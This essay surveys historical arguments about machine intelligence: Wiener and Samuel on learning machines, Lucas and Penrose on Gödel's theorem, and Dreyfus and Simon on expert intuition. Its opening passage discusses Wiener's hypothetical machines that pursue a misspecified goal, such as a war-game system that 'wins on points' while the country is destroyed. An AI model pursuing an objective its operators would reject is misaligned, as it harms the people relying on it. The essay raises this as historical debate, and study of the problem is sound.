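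This worried him because a learning machine can reach its conclusions by stages that its programmer does not understand, and it may act faster than anybody can follow. People could in theory examine and criticise its actions, but perhaps only after the damage was done. He imagined a factory programmed for maximum output that bankrupts its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped it. He also imagined a machine trained on war games to decide when to launch a nuclear attack. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points even if the country did not survive. The second example had some basis in fact. As Hong (2004) recounts in *Man and Machine in the 1960s*, a president who sent bombers had two or three hours to recall them, but nobody could recall a missile.

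Samuel replied in *Science* that September. As quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine "is not a genie", does not work by magic and has no will. He argued that, barring the occasional malfunction, only what has been put into a machine comes out of it, and that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, "as specified in advance", or subsidiary ones derived from these by the programmer's rules.

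The two men disagreed partly because they did not distinguish, as Turing had in 1951, between giving an order and knowing what would result. Samuel was right that the machine only followed orders, since anyone with enough patience could trace each weight back to the games the machine had played and the rules he had written. But his own experiments show that he did not know what those rules would produce.

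Wiener drew the same distinction in his later book. He accepted that the designer had, in one sense, built in all the machine's unexpected intelligence, but he denied that the designer must have foreseen its new habits. He argued that if Samuel had foreseen them, Samuel should have beaten the machine easily. This does not follow, because someone can know exactly how a pocket calculator works and still lose to it at multiplication. The program's improvement over its test games is better evidence. It played extremely poorly in its first seven games with the same basic method of search, so raw speed does not explain the improvement. Most of the improvement must have come from the changing formula, whose values Samuel did not know beforehand.

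Samuel's point about intentions is stronger. He had decided that having more pieces than the opponent was good. He noted in 1959 that if he had reversed the sign on piece advantage, the program would have played to lose its pieces, and learning would have made it better at losing them. It had no way to reject the goal. The weight it came to put on the centre was what he meant by a subsidiary intention.

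However, this does not answer Wiener's warning. The bottle factory has no will either, and it ruins its owner because he specified the wrong purpose and the machine correctly derived everything else from it. Wiener made the same point with the story of the monkey's paw, in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death. An intention can derive strictly from the programmer's instructions and still be one he would have rejected if he had foreseen it. Wiener did invite the reply about wills, though, by comparing intelligent machines to a clever Greek slave who ends up dominating his Roman master. Unlike a slave, the checkers program had nothing corresponding to wishes of its own.

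Samuel denied that machines have purposes of their own, and added that anyone who disagreed must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion. This assumes that nothing mechanical could have a genuine will, which many compatibilists would deny. The dispute has revived now that programs act as agents, but it makes little difference to what machines can achieve. The checkers program needed no will to beat Samuel, and he had concluded in 1959 that learning programs could greatly outperform an average person.

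Samuel held to both opinions. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the new field "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Samuel (1981), in draft comments on an older paper by Wiener, expected computers to take over many tasks once thought to require people, and described Wiener's later fears as an "almost paranoid obsession". Yet he endorsed Wiener's 1952 statement that the danger in machines came from "our own stupidities and shortcomings" and not from any independent will.

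## 1961 to the 1990s: The argument that mathematical intuition cannot be computed

Samuel could not program the checkers concepts that he could not define, but he saw this as a limit of the methods of 1959. In 1961 the Oxford philosopher John Lucas argued for a permanent limit. He claimed that for every machine there is a truth of arithmetic that a person can recognise but the machine cannot produce. He based this on a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in two books, published in 1989 and 1994.

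### Intuition and ingenuity

Long before he wrote about thinking machines, Turing (1938) divided mathematical reasoning into intuition and ingenuity in his doctoral thesis, *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals*. Intuition means making spontaneous judgments, which are often right but not always. For example, someone may judge, before seeing a proof, that every whole number breaks down into primes in only one way. Ingenuity means arranging propositions, and perhaps drawings, so that nobody could seriously doubt the intuitive steps that remain.

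This definition leaves open whether a brain produces its intuitions by computation. The philosopher Proudfoot points out that a spontaneous judgment may still have causes the person is not conscious of.

A formal system is a set of axioms and rules in which a machine can check every step of a proof. It reduces the need for intuition, because once people have used intuition to accept the axioms and rules, they need only ingenuity to find the steps that lead to a theorem. In theory they could do without ingenuity too, because a machine could list all the proofs until the theorem turned up. Turing described this as replacing ingenuity with patience. Some people hoped that a finite set of rules could also replace all intuition in mathematics, until Gödel's theorem ended that hope in 1931.

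### Gödel's theorem

The theorem applies to any formal system F that includes the arithmetic of addition and multiplication and is consistent, meaning it never proves both a statement and its denial. For every such F, there is a true sentence of arithmetic, G, that F cannot prove. In effect, G states that F cannot prove G.

A sentence about numbers can describe proofs because Gödel found a way to encode symbols as numbers. In the version Turing used, an opening bracket is 1, a closing bracket is 2 and the letter a is 5. The string "(a)" becomes 2¹ × 3⁵ × 5² = 12,150, and factorising that number recovers the string. A proof is a long string of symbols, so it has a number too, and whether it proves a given sentence becomes an arithmetical question about the two numbers.

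A sentence that refers to itself can be built from a numbered template with a blank: "F cannot prove the sentence that results from filling in template number __ with its own number." Filling the blank with this template's own number produces a sentence, G. G is about the sentence that results from filling in this template with its own number, and that sentence is G itself.

If F could prove G, some number would encode the proof. F could prove by calculation that the number does so, and would therefore also prove that a proof of G exists. That is the denial of G, so F would be inconsistent. So if F is consistent, it cannot prove G, which is what G states, and G is therefore true.

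Feferman explains in *Penrose's Gödelian argument* that ordinary arithmetic is enough to prove that G is equivalent to the statement that F is consistent. Since a consistent F cannot prove G, it cannot prove its own consistency either, which is Gödel's second theorem.

### Turing's attempt to do without intuition

People who trust F can add its consistency as a new axiom. The stronger system, F₁, proves G but has a Gödel sentence of its own, so they can add the consistency of F₁, and so on. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ordinal logics* (1998) describes how Turing carried this process beyond the finite. One can pool the theorems of F₁, F₂, F₃ and all the rest in a single system, F_ω, and then add its consistency. The numbers used to continue counting past an infinite sequence are called ordinals. Turing asked whether every problem of a certain kind has a solution at some stage.

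Trusting F has to mean more than believing it is consistent. Feferman gives the example of ordinary arithmetic plus the false axiom that arithmetic is inconsistent. Arithmetic cannot refute this axiom, so the combined system is consistent. But adding the true statement that the combined system is consistent produces a contradiction, because that statement implies that arithmetic is consistent.

Turing found that his method could, in a sense, prove every true statement of the form "every number has property P" by stage ω + 1, provided that a machine can check the property for each number. Fermat's Last Theorem, then unproved, has this form. Yet Turing wrote that his own result was "of no value".

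Reaching a stage beyond the finite ones, however, requires a formula that describes how to get there, and many formulas can describe the same stage. Turing showed how to turn a statement such as Fermat's Last Theorem into a formula that describes a genuine stage if the statement is true and leads in a circle if it is false. Someone who accepted this formula could prove the theorem almost at once. But to know that the formula described a genuine stage, they would already have to know that the theorem was true.

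Intuition is therefore needed again when somebody has to choose how to continue. The steps within each system are mechanical, but recognising a formula as genuine is not. No algorithm can do it in every case, and Turing did not claim that people can. He described an imaginary "oracle" that answers questions no Turing machine can settle, and some readers have taken it for a model of intuition. *Alan Turing*, an article on his work, objects that the oracle is too powerful to be one, since it can tell at once how any Turing machine will behave, which no human being could do. The same kind of argument shows that a machine with such an oracle is also incomplete.

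### Lucas's argument

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, used the theorem to argue that minds are not machines:

1. Suppose that some machine is a complete model of a human mind.
2. The machine has a fixed stock of initial assumptions and kinds of operation, so whatever it can produce as a truth of arithmetic is a theorem of some formal system F.
3. If F is consistent, the machine cannot produce F's Gödel sentence G as true.
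4. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that G is true.
5. The person can do something that the machine cannot, so the machine is not a complete model of the mind.

An obvious response is to give the machine G as an extra axiom. Lucas replied that this makes a different machine with its own Gödel sentence. The same is true of a machine with a rule for adding Gödel sentences endlessly, because the rule becomes part of the system. In his words, "the mind always has the last word". Turing's thesis gives a reason to doubt this. To keep ahead of the machine, a person has to recognise increasingly complicated systems as trustworthy, and nobody has shown that people can do so forever.

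Lucas expected machines to outdo people in many respects, and he allowed that somebody could build a machine to simulate any particular piece of mental behaviour, though not all of them at once. He also granted that the question on which the machine fails is rather trivial. So if his argument works, it shows that a mind is not a machine, but it gives no reason to think that a machine will be bad at composing, or at most of mathematics.

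Turing had discussed an argument of this kind in 1950 as "the mathematical objection", using his own theorem in place of Gödel's. For any machine that answers yes-or-no questions, there is a question about a related machine that the first machine will answer wrongly or not at all. Turing admitted that we feel superior when a machine fails like this, but he didn't think the feeling very important, since we often give wrong answers ourselves. He added that there would be "no question of triumphing simultaneously over *all* machines", because we would have beaten only one, and another might be cleverer than we are.

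Lucas answered that he did not need to beat every machine at once. He compared the dispute to a game in which his opponent names a machine and Lucas finds something a mind can do that the machine cannot. If a mind is a machine, it must be some particular machine, so his opponent should be able to name one that Lucas cannot beat. This is a fair answer to Turing's remark about triumphs. But Turing had also said that nobody had offered any proof that the human intellect is free of such limits, and Lucas can win a round only if he can see that G is true.

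### Whether a person can know that G is true

Gödel's reasoning shows that *if* F is consistent, then G is true. F can prove this too. A person who has followed the reasoning can go further than a machine that runs F, and conclude that G is true, only by knowing that F is consistent.

Most mathematicians are sure that ordinary arithmetic is consistent, but this gives people no advantage over machines in general, because a machine with stronger axioms can prove it. Lucas's argument requires a person to know that the particular system his opponent proposes as a model of that person's mind is consistent. If the proposal is correct, that system can prove everything the person could ever prove.

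The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* reports that, before Lucas's paper appeared, the philosopher Hilary Putnam objected to him in conversation that if we are consistent machines, we should expect to be unable to establish our own consistency. Putnam also suggested that we might be inconsistent machines. In standard logic everything follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent machine could prove its Gödel sentence G, and G would no longer mark a difference between the machine and us.

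Lucas thought our inconsistencies were mistakes, like the occasional malfunctions of a machine. He argued that if we were really inconsistent systems, we would be willing to assert anything, whereas we give up one of two conflicting beliefs once we notice the conflict. But we may not notice it for a long time. Lucas himself mentioned naive set theory, which was deeply embedded in common sense and turned out to be inconsistent. According to the encyclopedia, people might also reason by a paraconsistent logic, in which a contradiction does not imply everything. And we can be determined to remove contradictions when we find them without knowing that there are none.

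Lucas also pointed out that Gödel ruled out only a formal proof of F's consistency inside F, so a person could still argue for it informally from outside the system. The logician Gerhard Gentzen did something like this in the 1930s when he proved the consistency of arithmetic using a principle that arithmetic cannot prove. As the encyclopedia notes, the wider assumptions of such a proof must also be consistent, and it is unclear how anyone could prove the consistency of their own mind from outside it, as Gentzen did for arithmetic. Lucas's last defence was that we must assume our own consistency to think at all. Even if he was right, that assumption could be false.

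*Provability of Consistency* (2026) challenges Lucas's argument by trying to show that a machine can establish its own consistency, which Lucas denied. The usual formula for consistency is a single sentence about all proofs, and the paper argues that this demands more than consistency requires. It uses a "selector proof" instead, which is a procedure that takes any derivation and proves that it contains no contradiction, together with a proof that the procedure always works. Ordinary arithmetic can prove its own consistency in this sense. If such a proof counts as knowing one's own consistency, machines can have that knowledge too. However, the paper accepts that the machine still cannot prove the single sentence, so Lucas could still point to G.

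Paul Benacerraf objected in 1967 that a person has to understand a system well to write down its Gödel sentence, and that the program of a human mind might be too complicated for any human to understand. He argued that the theorem implies only that either no formal system captures everything people can do in arithmetic, or one does and people cannot comprehend its axioms. Lucas replied that other mathematicians and computers could help him find the sentence. With their help he might well find it, but he would still have to know that the system was consistent.

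In 1962 C. H. Whiteley offered a sentence to show that people have the same sort of blind spot: "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula." If Lucas asserts it, he contradicts himself. If he doesn't, it seems to be true, and everybody else can assert it. The example suggests that failing on a sentence designed around one's own limits is not evidence of an inferior mind, though some philosophers have defended Lucas on this point.

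### Gödel's own conclusion

Gödel drew a weaker conclusion than Lucas. In a 1951 lecture, which Feferman quotes, he said that either the human mind "infinitely surpasses the powers of any finite machine" or there are absolutely unsolvable Diophantine problems. A Diophantine problem asks about whole-number solutions to an equation. For example, 3x + 6y = 1 has none, because the left side is always a multiple of 3 and 1 is not. Gödel called a problem absolutely unsolvable if no proof the human mind could conceive would settle it.

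Suppose that a consistent machine captures all the mathematics that people could ever prove. Then its Gödel sentence is true, but people can never prove it. Mathematicians can restate such a sentence as a problem about equations, so if people can solve every problem of that kind, no such machine exists. Both halves of Gödel's statement could also be true, in which case no such machine exists and there are still problems about equations that people can never solve.

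Lucas's conclusion follows only if there are no unsolvable problems, and Gödel's theorem does not show that. Krajewski (2020) argues against both Lucas and Penrose but accepts that, as a consequence of Gödel's work, we cannot prove our own consistency. The logician George Boolos was wary even of Gödel's disjunction because he thought it far from obvious what it means to call a human mind a finite machine.

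### Penrose's first version

In *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), Penrose used Turing machines to argue against the possibility that Benacerraf and Gödel had left open. Suppose mathematicians use a procedure A to show that certain computations never halt. Given a program's number q and an input n, A stops only when it has established that program q runs forever on n.

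Running A on the pair (n, n) is a computation with one input, n, so it appears somewhere in the list of programs, say as number k. Running A on (k, k) is then the same computation as running program k on k. If this computation stopped, A would have established that it never stops. So if A is sound, meaning that it never leads to a false conclusion, the computation runs forever, which we have just worked out but A can never establish.

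Penrose concluded that mathematicians do not discover truths by an algorithm that they can know to be sound. His critics mostly accept this but reply that mathematicians might be using a sound algorithm without being able to know it is sound. Penrose found this implausible because mathematicians do not take obscure rules on trust. They accept a proof when they can reduce each step to something obvious. In 1994 he added that if a formal system captured our reasoning, we could see, one by one, that its axioms and rules were valid.

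In *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, Chalmers (1995) objected that F need not look like a list of axioms and rules. It might be a simulation of a whole brain that takes in a statement and outputs "yes" or "no". Logicians can convert such a program into axioms and rules, but the rules may be as complicated as the program. A mathematician can check every line of a proof without knowing how her brain decides that a line is obvious.

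She also couldn't discover by introspection which program she was. If brain scientists told her, she would be using information from outside F, and a machine given the same information could go beyond F too. An unknowable program therefore remains possible.

In his reply to Chalmers and eight other critics, Penrose (1996) granted that it was logically possible that we follow an unknowable algorithm, but he thought it far-fetched. Such an algorithm would have to handle subtle questions about infinite sets, which made no difference to our remote ancestors' survival. He thought it more likely that natural selection had favoured a general, non-computational ability to understand. But a general ability to learn and reason might also be computational, and people could apply it to set theory long after it evolved for other purposes. Penrose's argument now rested on a judgement of plausibility, which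 Gödel's theorem cannot settle.

### "I am F"

*Shadows of the Mind* also contains an argument that does not require anybody to inspect F. Penrose was surprised that, of his nine critics, only Chalmers discussed it. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that I am F, which is short for saying that F captures every method of proof open to human beings.
2. Our methods of proof are sound, so on this supposition F is sound. So is F′, which is F with the extra statement "I am F".
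3. On this supposition, then, the Gödel sentence of F′ is true.
4. F′ cannot prove its own Gödel sentence.
5. But I have just derived that sentence from the supposition that I am F, which is exactly the kind of reasoning that F′ should capture.
6. This is a contradiction, so I am not F, whichever system F may be.

Chalmers thought this argument was much better than the earlier ones. He traced its flaw to the claim that we know our own methods are sound, because that claim leads to a contradiction even without assuming that we are machines. He credited the idea to Daryl McCullough, another critic.

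A reasoner who is certain of being sound falls into a contradiction when it considers the sentence "I do not believe this sentence". If it believed the sentence, it would believe something false, so, being certain that it is sound, it concludes that it does not believe it. But that is what the sentence states, so the reasoner concludes that the sentence is true and therefore believes it. Chalmers's formal version assumes that the reasoner can do arithmetic, can draw simple inferences and knows what it believes, but not that it is a computer. He concluded that we may well be sound but cannot be certain of it.

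Penrose replied that the paradox arises only if the reasoner may hold beliefs about anything. He restricted his argument to claims that a particular computation never halts. To show that a reasoner can trust itself about these claims, he imagined one that asserts such a claim exactly when it is true. This reasoner can know without contradiction that it is always right, because "I do not believe this sentence" is not a claim that a computation never halts.

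This reply has some force. For a computer program, the paradoxical sentence is a claim of the permitted kind, because it is equivalent to the claim that a search through the program's output will never find that sentence. So Penrose can say that, within his restriction, only a computational reasoner runs into the contradiction. But one can avoid the contradiction either by denying that people are computational or by denying that they are certain of their own soundness. Penrose's imaginary reasoner knows the truth about every computation that never halts, and no human being does. The example shows that such a mind could trust itself completely, but it gives no reason to think that human minds are of that kind.

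Feferman, a logician at Stanford, found several technical errors in Penrose's book, though he did not think that these alone undermined its conclusions. He was convinced that a computational model of the mind is extremely implausible, but the Gödelian argument did not strengthen his conviction. He was more impressed by how mathematicians find proofs, through a mixture of rough reasoning, insight and inspiration for which there are no general rules. He thought it ridiculous to suppose that they search mechanically through all possible proofs.

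Gödel's theorem concerns what a system can prove, not how anyone looks for the proof, so it has no bearing on the claim that mathematicians find proofs without listing every possible one. A program need not list them all either, and AI systems have since proved open conjectures without doing so.

### Penrose's quantum proposal

If human understanding is not computational, something in the brain must do what no computer can. Penrose looked for it in physics, but the known laws seemed to him computable apart from chance, and chance would not explain how people recognise mathematical truths. An ordinary quantum computer would not help either, because a Turing machine can work out the same results given enough time. He therefore proposed that a future theory joining quantum physics with gravity would contain a process that is neither computable nor random, and that the brain uses this process,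 perhaps in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside cells.

Penrose proposed that quantum processes in microtubules explain consciousness as well as mathematical intuition. Chalmers replied that it is no easier to see why these processes should produce conscious experience than why computation should. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), which sorts the objections to the idea that computers could be conscious, places the Gödelian argument among those that concern inputs and outputs. That seems right, because Lucas and Penrose claim that people give answers that no computer could give, whatever the person or the computer feels.

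Even if Penrose's physics were correct, it would limit computer programs, but engineers could perhaps build a device that used the same physical process as the brain. Lucas similarly allowed that a sufficiently complicated system of valves and relays might one day get the Gödel question right, but said that it would then no longer be a machine in his sense, and its makers would have created a mind.

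### Machines that make mistakes

Lucas's machine produces only theorems of a consistent system, which a learning system usually doesn't do. Turing distinguished errors of functioning, when a machine breaks down, from errors of conclusion, when a working machine prints something false. A program that generalizes from examples will sometimes make errors of conclusion. Gödel's theorem does not rule out such a program asserting G, because the theorem applies to consistent systems, and the program's assertions over its lifetime may contradict one another.

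Lucas had considered a machine of this sort, which the logician Hartley Rogers had suggested. It would adopt unproved statements such as Goldbach's conjecture as provisional axioms and drop any that led to a contradiction. Lucas objected that it might mistakenly adopt the denial of G. He also argued that if the machine chose its axioms by definite rules, he could construct a Gödel sentence for those rules as before, and that a fallible machine would not escape his argument by correcting itself.

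Lucas's argument works if the machine only ever adds axioms, but it is less clear that it works if the machine can also retract them. To apply Gödel's theorem to the statements that survive all correction, Lucas needs a mechanical way of listing them. There may not be one, because the machine can't establish at any point that it will never retract a given statement.

A program that may correct its answers can eventually reach values that no program can compute in the usual sense. One example is the uncomputable function S(n), the longest run of any n-state Turing machine that halts. A program can run all the n-state machines and keep reporting the longest run that has ended so far. It may correct its answer many times, but it eventually reaches S(n) and stays there, though its output never shows that the answer is final. A similar program can handle Gödel sentences. Given any system F, it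 outputs that F's Gödel sentence G is true, then searches for a contradiction in F and withdraws the answer if it finds one. Its final answer is correct for every F.

People who think that minds are machines can therefore explain how a machine might come to accept its own Gödel sentence, although the machine would not have proved the sentence and could have been wrong. Lucas and Penrose can reply that people *know* such sentences to be true and do not merely guess well. But then they have to show that people have this certainty about the system that describes their own reasoning, which Putnam and Chalmers denied.

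Penrose answered that mathematicians' errors are correctable and that his argument concerned the ideal against which they correct them. He admitted that it might seem reasonable to suppose that actual mathematicians are computational and only the ideal is not, but he asked how they could then come close to that ideal. The program that settles on S(n) partly answers this question, because it approaches something non-computable by mechanical steps. It is far too slow to be a model of how a mathematician thinks, but it shows that coming close to such an ideal does not require a non-computational mind.

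Recent work on AI applies Gödel's ideas without drawing Lucas's conclusion. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) looks for limits on systems that are accurate and that people trust, and explicitly does not try to separate AI from human reasoning. *A Non-Formulable Theorem* (2026) considers a language model whose answers pass through a verifier. The verifier can improve correctness, but the paper argues that the verifier only moves the incompleteness elsewhere. The paper adds that human mathematical reasoning has the same limit if it is also a finite system of rules.

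## 1965 to 1997: The argument that expert intuition cannot be written as rules

Lucas and Penrose based their argument on mathematics. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who taught at MIT in the early 1960s, was more interested in everyday judgments, such as which sense of a word is meant or where a chess position is weak. He believed that people make these judgments without following rules, and that digital computers would do badly at them because everything must be made explicit for a computer.

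Hubert Dreyfus was partly reacting to the optimism of AI's founders. In 1957 one of them, Herbert Simon, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, prove an important new theorem and write music that critics admired. Dreyfus (1965) compared the field to alchemy in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California. He found that work on games, problem solving and translation had begun with quick successes on easy cases and then stalled. For example, a chess program that Simon had helped to write lost to a ten-year-old novice in 1960. Dreyfus thought that calling such work progress towards human intelligence was like climbing a tree and claiming progress towards the moon.

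A few years of slow progress could not show a limit in principle, so Dreyfus also needed to say what people do that a program cannot.

### Zeroing in and counting out

Simon and his colleague Allen Newell had asked people to think aloud while they solved problems. One chess player first noticed that an enemy rook was undefended, then worked through the moves that might exploit this. Dreyfus called working through the moves "counting out" and agreed that computers can do it, but he asked how the player had noticed the rook. Simon's group estimated that a player considers far fewer than 100 positions before moving, so this player could hardly have found the rook by running through the possibilities one by one.

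Dreyfus answered that the player "zeroed in" on one area of the board. The rest of the board stayed at the edge of the player's attention but made that area look promising. In the same way, the front of a familiar house looks thicker than a stage set because we are dimly aware of the rooms behind it.

Simon's group supposed that the player had searched unconsciously. Dreyfus replied that if this unconscious search was fast and accurate, the player should have let it run until the best move came to mind, and if it was poor, searching consciously would hardly help. His reply is a good reason to think that noticing and counting out are different processes, but noticing could still be a computation. A brain or a machine could use one kind of computation to recognise patterns and another to check moves.

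### Which facts matter

Dreyfus thought the difficulty was worse outside games, because nobody can list in advance all the facts that might matter. His example was betting on a horse. A bettor usually looks at the horse's age, jockey and past results, and a machine restricted to these facts might do better than the average bettor. But occasionally the race depends on something else, such as the horse's allergy to goldenrod or a quarrel between the jockey and the owner. A program that checked every fact that could matter would never finish. If it ignored everything outside a fixed list, it would sometimes miss what an intelligent person would notice.

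Dreyfus argued that adding a program to pick out the relevant facts would not solve the problem, because that program would need another program to determine what is relevant, and so on, unless a programmer stepped in. He thought programmers were doing this. One of Newell and Simon's programs planned its logic proofs by first ignoring inessential steps, but Newell and Simon had sorted its twelve operations into eight essential and four inessential ones before it ran.

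The example shows that a fixed list of facts is not enough, but it overstates how good human bettors are. They don't consider every fact either, and most would miss the allergy. To match them, a machine only has to notice unusual facts about as often as they do. The regress also stops if the machine learns what is relevant through training instead of from a further rule. Samuel's checkers program had already learned which features of a position to weigh heavily, though it could choose only from a list he had written.

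### The four assumptions

In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), Dreyfus attributed the confidence of AI researchers to four assumptions:

1. The biological assumption is that the brain processes information in separate steps, using something like on/off switches.
2. The psychological assumption is that the mind works by applying formal rules to pieces of information, whatever the brain is made of.
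3. The epistemological assumption is that formal rules can express all knowledge, even if people do not use those rules themselves.
4. The ontological assumption is that the world consists of independent facts, which separate symbols can represent.

Dreyfus argued that AI could not succeed unless at least one of these assumptions was true, and that researchers treated them as axioms when they were hypotheses. He challenged the biological assumption with evidence that nerve cells, unlike switches, add up signals of varying strength before they fire. Few researchers still held this assumption by the early 1970s. He challenged the psychological assumption by arguing that people rely on background common sense that they have never put into words.

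The last two matter more for machines, because a program could work by rules that no person uses. Dreyfus answered that much of what people know is skill, which they cannot state as facts, and that facts get their meaning from the situation. "Stand near me" means one thing to a child in a crowd and another to a fellow physicist at a bomb test. Separate definitions of the words would leave out the purpose of the request, which the listener uses to judge how near to stand.

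### Rules of conduct and laws of behaviour

Turing had replied to a similar argument in 1950. He agreed that nobody could write rules telling people what to do in every situation. A driver may have a rule to stop at a red light and go at a green one, but a faulty signal might show both. Stopping seems safest, but even that may cause difficulty later.

Some people concluded from this that human beings are not machines. In Turing's reconstruction, their argument was that people would be machines if they had a complete set of rules to live by, and that since they have no such rules, they are not machines. This is like arguing that Rex would be an animal if he were a cat, and that since he is not a cat, he is not an animal.

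Turing thought that the argument also confused rules of conduct with laws of behaviour. Rules of conduct are instructions that a person can be aware of and act on, such as "stop if you see red lights". Laws of behaviour are laws of nature that apply to a person's body, such as "if you pinch him he will squeak". Somebody without complete rules of conduct may still be subject to complete laws of behaviour, which would make them a kind of machine. We can look for such laws only by observation, and we could never be sure that we had looked hard enough to rule them out. Turing's small program on the Manchester computer followed exact laws, but he doubted that anyone could discover them from its answers, even in a thousand years.

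Dreyfus accepted in 1965 that a digital computer with enough memory and time could in principle simulate the brain, since the brain presumably obeys physics and chemistry. He objected that nobody knew the equations, and that the machines of the time would take far too long to solve them for even the simplest reaction.

Readers of Dreyfus often confuse two claims. The first is that nobody can capture intuition in explicit rules, meaning statements about rooks, engines or patients that an expert could give to a programmer. The second is that no computation of any kind can do what intuition does. Only the second would be a limit in principle on AI, but nearly all of Dreyfus's evidence is about the first, and his concession about simulating the brain counts against the second.

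### From novice to expert

Hubert Dreyfus developed the first claim with his brother Stuart, an applied mathematician, in *Mind over Machine* (1986). Expert systems were then at the height of their popularity. To build one, engineers interviewed a specialist, such as a doctor, and wrote down what they learned as a long list of if-then rules. The brothers argued that this method misunderstood what expertise is. Stuart Dreyfus (2004), in *The Five-Stage Model of Adult Skill Acquisition*, illustrates their account with someone learning to drive:

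1. A novice follows rules about things that anyone can recognise, such as changing to second gear when the speedometer reads 10.
2. An advanced beginner has learned from examples to recognise things that are hard to define, such as the sound of a straining engine, and follows maxims about them.
3. A competent driver notices too many things to deal with at once, and so picks a goal that determines which of them to ignore. When leaving a motorway on a curve, the driver concentrates on speed and works out whether it is too high.
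4. A proficient driver feels immediately that the car is going too fast, but still has to decide whether to brake.
5. An expert's foot simply comes off the accelerator and presses the brake by the right amount.

On this account, people use rules until they become good at something. An expert asked for rules can recall only the ones that beginners learn, so a program built from those rules should get no further than competence. The brothers accepted that experts fall back on calculation in unfamiliar situations.

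The stages are less firmly established than the numbered list suggests. Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1980), in *A Five-Stage Model of the Mental Activities Involved in Directed Skill Acquisition*, had listed a different five stages, with no advanced beginner and "mastery" at the top. They based the stages mostly on how pilots, chess players and others described their own learning, but they also cited an experiment in which psychologists tested people's reasoning. Asked which of four envelopes they had to turn over to check the rule that every sealed letter has a fivepenny stamp, 22 of 24 people correctly chose the sealed envelope and the one with a fourpenny stamp. Only seven succeeded at a version that had the same logic but used arbitrary symbols. If people reasoned by applying abstract rules, the two versions should have been equally hard.

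The brothers also ran their own experiment. Julio Kaplan, an international chess master, played at five seconds a move while adding up numbers he heard at about one a second. He more than held his own in a series of games against a slightly weaker master. This suggests that a strong player can find good moves with almost no conscious analysis, but it doesn't show what Kaplan's brain was doing in those five seconds. Stuart Dreyfus himself writes that an expert's brain gradually divides situations into ever finer classes, each with its own response, and computers can also sort inputs into classes. The 1980 report acknowledges that there is "no in-principle argument" against the brain's storing what it learns as abstract rules, only a lack of evidence that it does.

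The brothers thought that learners also have to care how well they do. They cited Patricia Benner's research, which found that student nurses who avoided emotional involvement stopped improving. They argued that a computer can reach its goals but does not care whether it wins. People may well need to care in order to learn, but Samuel's program improved at checkers without feelings, so not every learner needs them.

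### Simon's reply: intuition as recognition

Simon agreed that experts see what to do without working it out, but he did not think this was mysterious. He described intuition as "nothing more and nothing less than recognition" (quoted in Medical Xpress, 2013). When someone glances at dark clouds and picks up an umbrella, the clouds are a cue that brings back what the person already knows, without any reasoning about the weather. In a passage quoted by the decision-making website Farnam Street, Simon wrote that experts can recognise a very large number of such cues and retrieve from memory what to do about each.

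His best-known evidence came from chess. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot had found that masters consider better moves than weaker players, but not more of them. Masters could also rebuild a position almost perfectly after seeing it for a few seconds. Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, repeated the memory test with a master, a good club player and a beginner. Each looked for five seconds at a position from the middle of a real game, with 24 to 26 pieces, and then tried to set it up from memory. On average the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the club player eight and the beginner four.

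Chase and Simon then put the pieces on random squares. The master's advantage disappeared, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done with real positions. So the master did not simply have a better memory.

They proposed that the master remembers groups of pieces, which they called chunks, much as a reader remembers words rather than separate letters. They took a pause of more than two seconds between pieces to mean that the player was starting a new chunk. The master's first chunk contained 3.8 pieces on average and the beginner's 2.4. More than three quarters of the master's chunks were of three familiar kinds, such as a chain of pawns or a castled king with its defenders. They had predicted that all three players would recall the same number of chunks, but the master recalled about eight and the beginner about five.

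Three players are too few to establish much, and the result for random positions later needed correcting. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, compared experiments by several researchers and found that the strongest group recalled random positions better than the weakest in 12 of 13 cases. The difference is small, since players rated 400 points higher on the Elo scale recall about one more piece from a random position, compared with about five more from a real one. This fits the idea of chunks, because familiar groups of pieces sometimes turn up by chance, and a player who knows more of them will spot more. Gobet and Simon also used a computer program that learned chunks from real games. The more chunks it had learned, the better it recalled random positions.

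These experiments show that a master's memory for chess depends on familiar patterns, and that a program can reproduce at least part of this. They do not show how a master chooses a move, because nobody had to choose one. Other evidence suggests that quick recognition matters in play. In 2004 the psychologist Bruce Burns found that results in very fast chess account for about 81% of the variation in players' ordinary ratings.

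The two sides therefore agreed about much of what experts do. Chase and Simon even wrote that a master is right to say that he "sees" the best move. According to *The central role of memory in expert management intuition*, the two sides differed mainly over whether experts take in a situation as a whole or analyse it into parts. One detail of the 1973 experiment supports the Dreyfuses on this point. The master complained that he could not get the "sense" of a position in the middle of an exchange, which suggests that he was trying to understand the whole game and not only to spot groups of pieces.

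But Simon's account explains why experts cannot state any rules, which the Dreyfuses had treated as evidence that they do not use them. Researchers have estimated that a master knows about 50,000 chunks. If each one suggests a move, the master is in effect using tens of thousands of rules and could not recite them. We should therefore expect experts to be unable to state any rules, whether or not their brains contain them.

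### Mac Hack and Deep Blue

Dreyfus wrote in 1965 that no chess program could play even amateur chess. Two years later Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at MIT, arranged for him to play Mac Hack, a program by Richard Greenblatt, and Dreyfus lost. A computing bulletin mocked him with a headline that paired his defeat with his story of a ten-year-old who had beaten a chess program. Dreyfus protested, correctly, that he had never said a computer would not play chess. He had described the programs of 1965 and granted that a machine could in principle calculate the whole game. But he had also suggested that programs might be near their limit, and within two years one had passed the amateur standard.

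Simon's prediction of a computer champion came true thirty years late. In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by two wins to one with three draws. It examined 100 to 200 million positions a second. In three minutes it could examine 18 to 36 billion, whereas a human player considers fewer than 100.

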